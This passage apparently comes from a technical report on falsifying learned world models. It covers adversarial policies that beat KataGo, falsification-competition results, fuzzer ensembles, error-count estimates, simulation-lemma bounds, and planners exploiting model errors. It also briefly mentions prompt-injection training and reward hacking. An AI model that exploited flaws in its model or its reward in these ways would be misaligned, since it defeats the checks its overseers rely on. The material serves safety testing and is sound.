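| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
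| KataGo after nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the final program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and it held out well against the new one when it searched harder. But the new adversary had trained with less than 5% of the program's compute and had never played against the intermediate versions. Most of the attacks were also variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences are subtle to humans and don't make the attacks much harder to defend against, yet the program's defence against one variation often failed against the next.

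In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work, a person who identifies himself as KataGo's developer offers an explanation. There are an enormous number of ring positions, which differ in size, in what lies inside and in the surrounding stones. They rarely occur in self-play, so the network has little data on them. An adversary that finds one or two flaws has no incentive to look for others, so each repair fixes only the flaws that adversary found.

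Later work in other settings is more mixed. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to exploit a self-play program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against varied opponents made policies for a two-player game harder to exploit, but a trained exploiter still beat each policy more than half the time. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that mixing transformer layers into a Go network made the ring attack significantly less successful. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against a learning attacker became steadily better at resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text they process), including on held-out tests. However, some of the attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks.

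A team using repeated repair should therefore not take a falling failure rate as a sign that errors are running out. It should occasionally train or configure a new searcher that doesn't start from the earlier ones, and measure how long it takes to find a failure. In the Go experiment, the fresh adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of processor time, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the unprotected program.

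### Does a stronger planner find everything a weaker searcher would?

A stronger planner's reach doesn't always contain a weaker one's, so testing with the strongest available planner doesn't make other falsifiers unnecessary. In the Go results, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo had far more training and could search 10 million positions per move, but it had missed a flaw that the much weaker adversary found. The adversary found it because it had spent all its training on KataGo's mistakes.

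The comparison with world models is imperfect, partly because predictions are checked against different things. In self-play, KataGo's opponent uses the same network, so if the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it and the error survives. A simulator built from the robot's own laser scans shares the robot's errors in the same way. A real glass door stops the robot whatever the model predicts, so a planner tested in the real warehouse has a better source of correction than KataGo had.

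The other difference is that a Go program faces opponents who can look for its weaknesses, which objects like doors can't do. KataGo had been available since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. A test on the kind of games people usually played would have given a low failure rate, which would have been accurate until someone began playing to exploit the program. For a robot among shelves and walls, testing on normal tasks may therefore be adequate even if it misses errors that an adversary could find. It is much less adequate if thieves might learn which movements confuse the robot, or if the planner competes with other planners.

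The adversaries' small budgets show that a search aimed at a system's mistakes can find some of them with a fraction of the system's compute. But a search that finds one flaw quickly may miss many others, and the cart's random falsifier shows that a weak search can miss the one error that a planner hits every time. The deployed planner should be one of the falsifiers because its action distribution is the one that matters in ordinary use, but even if it finds no errors, a search that tries to make it fail is still needed.

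## Do several different falsifiers find more, and what do their differences reveal?

A team that drives the planner's normal tasks and then searches for ways to make it fail is already using two falsifiers. It can add others, such as random drives, a numerical optimiser or a language model that proposes routes. Extra falsifiers help if they find different errors, and comparing what they find can also give a rough idea of how many errors they all missed.

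### Why search methods reach different errors

Each search method builds in a guess about where the errors are. The table assumes the goal of the search is to maximise the mismatch between the world model and the reference.

| Method | How it chooses the next test | Errors it finds easily | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ignores earlier results | Those that affect many inputs | Rare ones |
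| Bayesian optimisation | Tests where its running estimate of the mismatch is high or uncertain | Those where the mismatch grows smoothly and few inputs matter | Abrupt ones, or those that need many inputs to be right at once |
| Evolutionary search | Varies and combines the best inputs so far | Those that small improvements lead to | Those without near misses |
| Tree search | Extends promising partial sequences | Those deep in a long sequence | Those that need an unpromising first step |
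| Gradient methods | Follow the slope of the mismatch | Those near the starting point, even with thousands of inputs | Those where the slope is zero |
| Language models | Reason from names and descriptions | Those that the description hints at | Those that depend on exact numbers |

Tree search can also reduce the amount of simulation needed. Elimelech and colleagues treat falsification as path planning, so each new test continues a run the simulator has already partly computed. On a simulated car with a neural-network controller, they report that their method did better than the alternatives they tried.

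The inputs a falsifier can try also limit its reach. FalCAuN, which learns a simplified copy of the system and searches the copy, sets a car's throttle only to 0, 50 or 100. It cannot find an error that appears only at a throttle of 45, however long it runs.

### Results from the falsification competitions

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify simulated machines. In its falsification category, each tool searches for inputs that make a simulated system break a given rule. The systems are mostly controllers, not world models, but the same search methods can be used to look for a world model's errors.

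The latest comparison, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), covers eight tools and random sampling. Each team ran its own tool ten times per rule, usually with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. For a rule that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, FalCAuN found a violation in all ten runs and random sampling found none. The results were reversed for a rule about the car's speed at low engine revs.

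Other methods differ as much. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten for five methods, with the average number of simulations in those successful runs in brackets. The competition fixed the form of the inputs for these tests. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Rule to break | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Tree search (ForeSee) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
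|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it | 10 (21) | 10 (10) | 10 (34) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| Gap between the last two of five cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (15) | 0 | 10 (4) | 10 (1) |
| A more complicated rule about two of the gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (32) | 10 (52) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) |
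| Levitating magnet settles near its target, with a loose tolerance | 4 (358) | 0 | 5 (809) | – | 10 (170) |
| Pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 10 (201) | 0 | – | 10 (5) |

ForeSee never broke the rule about the last two cars, which random sampling broke after about 12 tries. GLLMPro made the car exceed 120 in one simulation, but did worse than random sampling on the more complicated rule about gaps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CRLFal had only 100 simulations per run and Ψ-TaLiRo shared 1,500 among all the rules for a system. Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner because, they say, no tool has a definitive advantage.

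The strongest evidence for using different methods comes from a simulated steam condenser. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called FReaK broke the condenser's pressure rule in all ten runs, after about 45 simulations on average, while no other tool in that year's competition broke it. FReaK fits an approximate linear model to the system, works out which states that model can reach, and uses a solver to pick the most dangerous run. FReaK did not enter the 2026 competition, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year broke the rule.

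Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the allowed inputs break a rule. For the condenser, with inputs in a form the teams could choose, its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to zero, even though FReaK had found rule-breaking inputs every time. FReaK may have used inputs that Part-X's settings couldn't produce, or the share may be too small for Part-X to detect. Anyone who had only Part-X's result would have been far too confident that the condenser obeyed the rule.

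### What happened on the other seven rules

Language models did well in the 2026 competition. The language-model tool from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues came first on 14 of 21 rules against the 2025 entrants, including two ties, and came behind FReaK on the other seven. The table again gives successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Rule | Their language-model tool | Random sampling | FReaK |
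|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds | 0 | 1 (923) | 10 (9) |
| Car stays in third gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (2) | 10 (19) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 0 | 3 (932) | 10 (2) |
| Magnet settles near its target | 1 (97) | 10 (39) | 10 (2) |
| Magnet settles, with a loose tolerance | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) |
| Last two of five cars keep a minimum gap | 5 (59) | 0 | 10 (177) |
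| Steam condenser keeps its pressure | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) |

The language model had only 100 simulations per run, against 1,500 for the other tools. That could explain its five failures on the rule about the cars, where FReaK needed 177 simulations on average, but not its results on the first and fourth gears, where FReaK needed fewer than ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that gears take whole-number values, so the score stays flat over large areas and gives the search no direction.

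GLLMPro, by contrast, found violations of both gear rules in all ten runs of the 2026 competition. It used a larger model, a limit of 1,500 simulations, and inputs that stay constant and then jump. The form of the inputs may matter most, since random sampling's success rate on the first-gear rule rose from one in ten to ten in ten when the competition fixed the inputs in that form. So the earlier failures don't show that language models can't find such errors.

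Names help a language model guess where errors are, but they can also mislead it. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a small model the rule and the names of the inputs and outputs, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations to make the car exceed 120, compared with 25.2 without them. On the complicated rule about gaps, the same information reduced its successes from ten out of ten runs to five. A weaker model can also find what a stronger one misses. The open model gpt-oss-20b broke the fourth-gear rule in one of ten runs, after four simulations, while the generally better gpt-5-mini never did. That single success could be luck.

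### Do teams of fuzzers beat single fuzzers?

In software testing, *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) combined several fuzzers that differ in how they create inputs, choose which inputs to modify, and measure which parts of a program they have reached. It compared the combination with each fuzzer alone on a Google suite of real programs, giving both the same resources.

The combined fuzzers found 67% to 140% more distinct bugs than the individual fuzzers, but reached only 13% to 26% more code branches. In a further test on widely used software, the combination found 60 new vulnerabilities in 24 hours, while no single fuzzer found more than 35. Two refinements of AFL beat the original on 19 of 24 programs but lost on the other five, so a team can't just pick the best fuzzer in advance.

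Part of the gain comes from sharing what each falsifier finds. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that crashes only if it receives two particular words, one in each of its two inputs. One fuzzer can guess the first word and another can guess the second, but neither finds the crash if they run side by side without sharing. If each passes its useful inputs to the other, both can reach the crash. In a warehouse, one falsifier might work out how to call the lift, and another might then use that to find the errors on the upper floor.

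Later work shares computing time as well. *autofz* (2023) divides it among fuzzers while they run, according to how much each contributes, and gives all of it to one fuzzer if it is clearly ahead. This is a sensible way to find many bugs quickly, but it is less suitable for showing that few remain, because the fuzzers that lose their share may be the only ones that can reach the remaining bugs. A team making a safety claim should guarantee each falsifier a minimum share.

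### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching some more. If most of the second catch are marked, the first catch included most of the fish. The overlap between the errors found by two falsifiers can be used in the same way to estimate how many errors there are. Unlike the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates, this method doesn't require counts of how often each error appeared.

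Suppose falsifier A finds 30 errors in the warehouse model, falsifier B finds 20, and 12 are common to both:

1. A found 12 of B's 20 errors, or 60%.
2. If B's errors are typical, A found about 60% of all the errors.
3. A found 30, so the total is about 30/0.6 = 50. The general formula is 30 × 20/12.
4. Together they know of 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, so about 12 remain.

With counts this small, a standard approximation puts the total anywhere from the 38 known errors to about 61.

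The calculation assumes that the errors B found are no easier for A to find than the others. If both falsifiers find the same easy errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the model has 100 errors, 20 easy and 80 hard. A finds each easy error with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.15. B's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the average results.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
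|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Found by A | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Found by B | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Found by both | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The counts are the same as before, so the team again estimates 50, but the true total is 100 and 62 errors remain. If the team could separate the easy errors from the hard ones, it could apply the formula to each group and get 20 and 80. In practice it might group errors by a visible feature such as location. Grouping can't reveal errors that neither falsifier can reach, and if there were another thousand of those, the estimate would still be 50.

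The estimate can also be too high. If A searches mainly the aisles and B mainly the ramps, they may find only two of the same errors, and the formula then gives 300.

The method fails if the falsifiers share their finds, because A may lead B to errors that B would not have found alone. To get both the estimate and the extra reach from sharing, a team can run the falsifiers separately, count the overlap, and then let them share.

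### Why different searchers miss the same things

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, which makes a majority vote among them less reliable than engineers once hoped. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program ran on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if they failed independently.

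Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*², so over all inputs:

probability that both fail = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

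The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. For example, if *θ* is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, a program fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to falsifiers if we replace inputs with errors and failing with missing an error. If the two falsifiers use different methods, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the errors that are hard for one to find are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, and then the pair misses fewer errors than it would if the misses were independent. This is the reason to combine a random search with a language model instead of running two random searches.

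How much two clean campaigns lower the chance of an error depends on the correlation between the falsifiers' misses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model contains an error, and each of two falsifiers has a detection power of 0.9. If they miss errors independently, two clean campaigns lower the chance to about 1%. If both always find the same 90% of possible errors and miss the rest, the chance falls only to about 9%, the same as after one clean campaign.

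A team can measure how much two falsifiers' blind spots overlap by running both on the same models with planted errors and counting the errors that both miss. If there are 200 planted errors and each falsifier misses 20, both should miss about two if their misses are independent. If both miss the same 15, the second falsifier has added little. This test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

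### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose random drives produce a counterexample that the language model never found. The team can start the language model's search right next to it and see what happens:

- **It now finds the error.** The difficulty was getting there, as with the upper floor and the lift. Sharing finds should help, and the team should look for other places behind the same kind of barrier.
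- **It can't express the input.** FalCAuN can't set a throttle of 45, for example. The team has found a region that this falsifier never covers, so its clean campaigns give no evidence about it.
- **It runs the input but reports no mismatch.** The falsifiers probably use different tolerances or references, or one reference contains a fault.

In the competitions, an independent checker reruns the inputs that the tools report, which shows how often the last case occurs. In 2026, Part-X reported breaking two fuel-control rules in all ten runs, but the checker confirmed none of these violations. The report gives no reason.

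Some other disputes have known causes. ARIsTEO, another of the tools, kept the throttle just below a limit of 61.2 degrees, but the results file rounded the value to exactly 61.2, which was not allowed. FalCAuN samples the system only at set moments, so it can report a violation that disappears when the checker includes the moments in between. In 2025, the checker also rejected several counterexamples for the magnet that people judged correct after inspecting them by hand, and nobody had time to find the checker's fault. A disputed counterexample is therefore worth investigating, even if the error is not in the model.

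### How to group counterexamples by cause

The overlap also depends on what counts as one error. If every failed drive counts separately, two falsifiers will almost never find the same error, and the estimated total is infinite. If failures are grouped too broadly, both falsifiers may find all the same errors, and the estimated number left to find will be zero.

One workable procedure is:

1. Rerun every counterexample on the reference, and on a second reference if there is one. Set aside any that don't reproduce.
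2. Shorten each remaining drive by removing or simplifying actions for as long as the mismatch stays above the tolerance. A 60-metre tour of the warehouse may shrink to "drive forwards through the opening".
3. Note where the prediction first goes wrong and how, for instance "stops at the opening, but the model says it continues". Ignore later mismatches in the same drive, which may only be consequences.
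4. Put drives with the same place and the same kind of mismatch in one provisional group.
5. Repair the model for one drive in a group and rerun all the drives from every group. Those that now pass probably share the cause. If a drive now fails at a later point, it has a further cause, so record that separately.
6. List which falsifiers found each cause, and calculate the overlap from that list.

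Step 5 can mislead if the repair is too narrow or too broad. A patch that covers one spot on the floor will make a single cause look like several, while retraining a learned model may fix unrelated errors at the same time. The team should therefore make the smallest repair that can be stated as a general rule. Someone who doesn't know which falsifier found which drive should do the grouping.

### Can several weak falsifiers replace one strong planner?

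Running several falsifiers protects against choosing the wrong one. If five take turns, one simulation each, the group needs at most five times as many simulations as its fastest member. On the pacemaker, that would be about 25, compared with 576 for random sampling in the runs where it succeeded. A team that knew the best method in advance would save a small number of simulations by using it alone, but the competitions suggest that nobody knows this.

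A simple falsifier can also find an error that a planner exploits, if it searches in the right direction. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, random pushes rarely reached the furthest wall, and combining several random falsifiers would only add more random pushes. A falsifier that pushed right for the whole run would probably hit that wall on the first try. Extreme and constant inputs are easy to test, and full throttle with no braking also made the simulated car exceed 120.

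The ratio *C* compares how often the planner and the falsifier try the same course of action. Suppose five falsifiers share the tests equally, each drawing its tests independently. If, for every course the planner might take, some falsifier tries it at least a tenth as often as the planner does, then *C* is at most 50, and 10,000 clean tests put an upper limit of 1.5% on the planner's error rate. If the planner favours a course that none of them tries, the tests give no limit, and adding falsifiers helps only if one of the new ones tries that course.

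It is hard to know in advance whether a falsifier will find the failures a stronger planner would reach, because the planner's choices depend on the errors in its model. On the steam condenser, several quite different tools failed, but another succeeded easily. Weaker adversaries can also succeed, as when Go adversaries beat a much stronger program.

The competitions and fuzzing studies can't settle the question, because they test controllers and programs, with no planner searching a faulty model. A direct test would plant errors in copies of a world model, then run both the group of falsifiers and the planner on each copy. The important figure is the number of errors that the planner exploited but every falsifier missed. Until someone has measured this for a system like the team's, a group of weak falsifiers should run alongside the planner, not replace it.

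## Can the reach that a falsifier must match be reduced?

A team that can't give its falsifiers the planner's reach can instead limit how much the planner gains from an error in the model. Missing an error matters less if the error can't make a bad plan look much better than a good one.

### If the model is accurate about every policy

A policy's value is the total score it earns on average. Suppose that the value the model predicts is within *e* of the real value for every possible policy. The policy that looks best on the model then falls short of the truly best one by at most 2*e*:

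1. Call the planner's choice A and the truly best policy B.
2. B's real value is at most *e* above its predicted value.
3. B's predicted value is no higher than A's, or the planner would have chosen B.
4. A's predicted value is at most *e* above its real value.
5. So B's real value is at most 2*e* above A's.

*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) both give this proof, which doesn't depend on how many candidates the planner scored. If the search is incomplete and A's predicted value is *s* below the highest predicted value, the loss is at most 2*e* + *s*, so searching harder improves the guarantee. The planner still favours overrated policies, but no policy is overrated by more than *e*.

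For example, if the warehouse map's length for every route is off by at most 2 metres, the planner's route is at most 4 metres longer than the shortest one. The glass door breaks this condition because the map is completely wrong about the route through the opening. Since *e* has to cover the policy with the largest error, this one error makes the bound useless.

Testing a sample of policies doesn't establish the condition either. The warehouse with 20 junctions has about a million routes. If 10,000 random ones show no error larger than *e*, then by the rule of three, up to roughly 315 of the million could still have one, and the planner will favour any of those that the model overrates.

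Yin and colleagues make a similar point about data. Most earlier methods estimate the value of a policy fixed in advance, which gives no useful bound for a policy chosen by optimising on the same data. They calculated how many runs are enough to estimate the value of every policy at once, using a model built by counting outcomes in those runs. For deterministic policies, the number grows as *H*³*S*/(*qε*²), where *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of situations, *ε* the allowed error and *q* the probability that a run includes the rarest reachable combination of situation and action.

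If estimates only have to be accurate for the policies that look nearly best on the model, the factor *S* disappears. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that methods of this kind can't avoid *S* when they cover all policies. Covering fewer policies doesn't remove *q*, though. With 20 steps, an accuracy of one step's maximum reward and a *q* of 1/2, the formula gives 16,000 runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. If random runs reach some place only once in 100,000 times, *q* is 1/100,000 and the formula gives 800 million runs.

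### How errors on single steps add up

The simulation lemma turns accuracy on single steps into accuracy on whole policies. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next situation, for any situation and action. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the model predicts correctly, and that the task ends with a fixed probability after each step, so that it lasts *h* steps on average. Lobel and Parr's proof then goes as follows:

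1. After one step, the model and reality agree on at least 1 − *δ* of the probability.
2. Each further step preserves at least 1 − *δ* of that agreement, so at least (1 − *δ*)ᵗ remains after *t* steps.
3. In the worst case, the rest earns the full reward in reality and nothing in the model, or the reverse. The expected rewards at step *t* therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)ᵗ.
4. Adding up the steps, weighted by the chance that the task is still running, gives a maximum error of *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)*δ*).

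The agreement in step 2 has the same form as the safety bound from Dalrymple and colleagues. When *δ* is small, the result is close to *δh*², so a task ten times as long allows errors about a hundred times as large. The original lemma, from 2002, gives *h*(*h* − 1)*δ*. It can count the same probability of error more than once, so for long tasks it exceeds the highest possible total reward.

The table uses *δ* = 0.001 and gives each figure as a share of that highest total. The last column is twice the improved bound, which follows from the 2*e* argument.

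| Average length of task | Error in a policy's value, original lemma | Error, improved bound | Planner's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 100 steps | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 steps | 99.9% | 50% | about 100% |
| 10,000 steps | about 1,000% | 91% | no useful limit |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound on the error, which shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. In this case, the real system stays in a rewarding situation forever, while in the model it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a situation with no reward.

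The lemma requires *δ* to hold everywhere. Random tests measure an average, but a map that is perfect except for one missing door has a *δ* of 1.

### Why almost every imperfect model reverses some rankings

A planner needs only the correct ranking of policies, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of ranking. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is actually better. The warehouse map is exploitable because it ranks the route through the opening above the route around the partition, even though the second route is better. A model that adds ten minutes to every route isn't exploitable, since the ranking stays the same. The definition doesn't require any planner to choose the overrated policy.

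According to the paper's main theorem, exploitation is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. For instance, if that policy turns left at a junction 70% of the time, the set also includes policies that turn left slightly more or less often. The theorem leaves out two uninteresting cases, where one of the models gives every policy the same value and where both models rank the policies in the same order.

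The argument relies on a policy's value changing smoothly with these probabilities. At any policy, one direction of adjustment improves the value fastest in the model, and another does so in reality. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the value in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. The paper proves that if the directions agree everywhere in a region, the model and reality rank the policies there identically.

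Allowing only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still contain all the small adjustments.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for errors in the reward rather than the dynamics, showing that reward hacking is also unavoidable on such large sets. But they showed that for a finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward that never reverses a ranking. The 2026 paper finds no matching guarantee for world models. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the dynamics, and probabilities can't be negated or rescaled as rewards can.

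This contrast has limits, because a finite list of policies can still be safe. The paper's counterexample has three policies, one that always earns the full reward, one that never earns any, and one that earns some. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no imperfect model ranks them differently without reversing anything, but a planner also has nothing to exploit. A planner with only two routes to choose from needs a model that ranks those two correctly. A general test for which lists are safe remains an open problem.

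On large sets, a reversal counts however small it is, so a map that is wrong by a millimetre may be as "exploitable" as one without the door. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version. A model is *ε*-exploitable if there are two policies that it and reality rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than *ε*. Both margins can exceed *ε* only if the model misjudges at least one of the policies by more than *ε*. Setting the improved error bound equal to *ε* and solving for the length of the task gives the safe horizon:

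*H*(*ε*, *δ*) = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

No reversal larger than *ε* is possible if the task lasts at most this many steps on average. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the average length below √(*ε*/*δ*). With a *δ* of 0.001 and a tolerance *ε* of one step's maximum reward, the first limit gives a safe horizon of about 33 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends it only about tenfold, to 317 steps. For a missing door, where *δ* is 1, the safe horizon is 2 steps.

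Within the safe horizon, the planner's loss is at most 2*ε*, by the 2*e* argument. The loss can exceed *ε* without a large reversal, for example if the model rates two policies as equal when one is much worse.

The formula is exact for the worst case but often pessimistic. In two of the paper's examples, which used 10-step tasks and very inaccurate models, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The theorems assume finitely many situations and actions.

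### Limiting the planner's search

The theorems limit what any planner could lose. A team can also restrict its own planner, most simply by having it score fewer candidates. With 90 candidates per plan instead of 9,000, a 1% limit on the planner's error probability requires 27,000 clean random tests instead of 2.7 million, and the planner sends the robot into the glass door about once in 1,100 plans instead of once in 12. But it will also miss the best route more often.

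Sometimes a planner can stop searching early without getting worse results. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tracked a planner that improves its plan by gradient steps in a simulated maze. Over the first 10 steps, the error after carrying out the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, although the model's own score kept improving. Each step mixes real improvement with an increase in the model's optimism.

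In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied only the number of planner updates for a single decision in a simulated block-pushing task. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one case, going from 4 to 12 updates reduced the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5 but turned a success into a failure. The experiment shows that extra planning can hurt, but it can't show how often, because the 16 cases came from eight scenes, each tried with two models, and both losses occurred in the same scene.

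Another restriction keeps the planner's actions close to ones the team has data on. *Back on Track* (2026) does this for a robot by sampling candidate actions near those of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. One reason is that ordinary actions can combine into an unusual sequence. Tian and colleagues found this on the cube task, where their round-trip check helped.

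### Penalising plans where models disagree

Many methods train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Two influential versions from 2020 are MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models are uncertain, and MOReL, which treats very uncertain steps as leading to a dead end. Both make the planner pessimistic where there is little data.

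Recent results cast doubt on the signal:

- **Its size can be far too small.** *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested models of a robot's movement trained independently of one another. At 100 steps ahead, a range that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time did so 15% of the time.
- **It works best where the team needs it least.** In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well on data like the task's own (a correlation of 0.68). Under random actions, the correlation was 0.03.
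- **It can lose touch with long predictions.** *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that disagreement stops tracking the accumulated error over long predicted sequences, and the models then overestimate rewards.

For the glass door, disagreement would probably be zero. Five maps made from the same laser scans all lack the door.

Pessimism can also reduce performance. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with two levers. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. The models disagree roughly ten times as much on the other lever, so a planner with a large enough penalty for disagreement never tries it, even if it pays far more. A planner without the penalty tries the unknown lever and then keeps using whichever is better. Compared with the penalized planner, it does slightly worse if the unknown lever is bad and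 much better if it is good.

The same work built a full method on this idea. It performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 standard datasets and set a new record on seven. It did best where the data were poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. So pessimism is not always worthwhile when judged by average performance. But these benchmarks measure average reward in simulation. Trying an unknown lever once uses up one pull, whereas trying an unknown opening at full speed may destroy a robot.

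The method also simulates 64 to 512 steps ahead. This simulation length is different from the safe horizon, which concerns how far ahead outcomes matter. A planner that simulates only five steps of a long task has to rely on a learned estimate for the value of everything after that, and the estimate can be more inflated than the simulation. The method still uses disagreement to decide where a simulated run should stop.

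### Models that allow a set of outcomes

A model can also list possible outcomes without probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour, and the planner can judge each plan by the worst of them. If the list includes what actually happens, the real result is at least as good as the worst case, however hard the planner searched.

With such a model, a missed test does less harm. Suppose the warehouse map treats every opening as possibly blocked by glass until someone has checked it. The planner then gains nothing from an unchecked opening and takes the 60-metre route. If the falsifier never reached an opening, the result is a detour instead of a collision, and each check makes the robot more useful. The check must establish that there is no door, because a door that stood open during a test drive may be shut later.

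The planner is too cautious wherever the set is too wide. If only one opening in 100 has a glass door, the robot drives an unnecessary 45 metres at each of the other 99 until somebody checks them. As the set grows, the planner may find no acceptable plan. A model that allows any outcome is never wrong, but no verifier could use it to prove a plan safe.

Braking gives a more typical trade-off. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, and has to stop within 1 metre, it could travel at up to 2 metres per second on the dry floor. If the model allows for both floors, its speed limit is 1.4 metres per second.

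A falsifier is still necessary because the guarantee depends on the set containing the true outcome. A counterexample is now an outcome outside the set. There are fewer of these, but if nobody thought to include glass doors, the set fails in the same way as the original map.

### Removing models during operation

If a set is too wide, observations can narrow it while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents a way to do this without losing the safety proof. Before deployment, the designers prepare a finite set of models. Each contains equations of motion, a control program and a machine-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe if the equations are right.

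They produce these models with verification-preserving updates, which change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller allow for it. Another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The system then repeats these steps as it runs:

1. Compare the last observed change with each model, and discard any model that can't explain it.
2. Work out which actions are safe under every model that remains.
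3. Let the learning algorithm choose among those actions. An active version sometimes insists on an action that would rule out a model.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if its starting set of models includes an accurate one and some action is always safe under every model not yet discarded. The active version eventually discards every wrong model if each situation also offers a safe action that would show that it is wrong.

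They tested the method on a simulated car that adjusts its speed to the car in front, with an unknown factor multiplying its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method by the same group had 204 and earned less reward. The factor stayed constant within each episode. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change mid-episode, for example if a robot rules out the wet-floor model and then meets a wet patch.

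The guarantee also fails if no model in the set is accurate. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under every remaining model, so if observations have eliminated all the models, it permits every action. A deployed version would need a rule to stop the robot at that point.

### Adapting to observed prediction errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, add a safety filter to a robot with a learned world model, without requiring the designers to list the alternatives. The filter estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as cautiously as possible from now on, and overrides the planned action if that is too close. The filter learned these estimates inside the world model, so the model's errors carry over into them.

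At each step, the filter compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the latest camera images. It sets a radius around the next predicted state and judges safety by the worst state within it. The radius grows with the recent prediction errors, up to a fixed maximum.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. A filter based on disagreement between models didn't react, because the models made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed.

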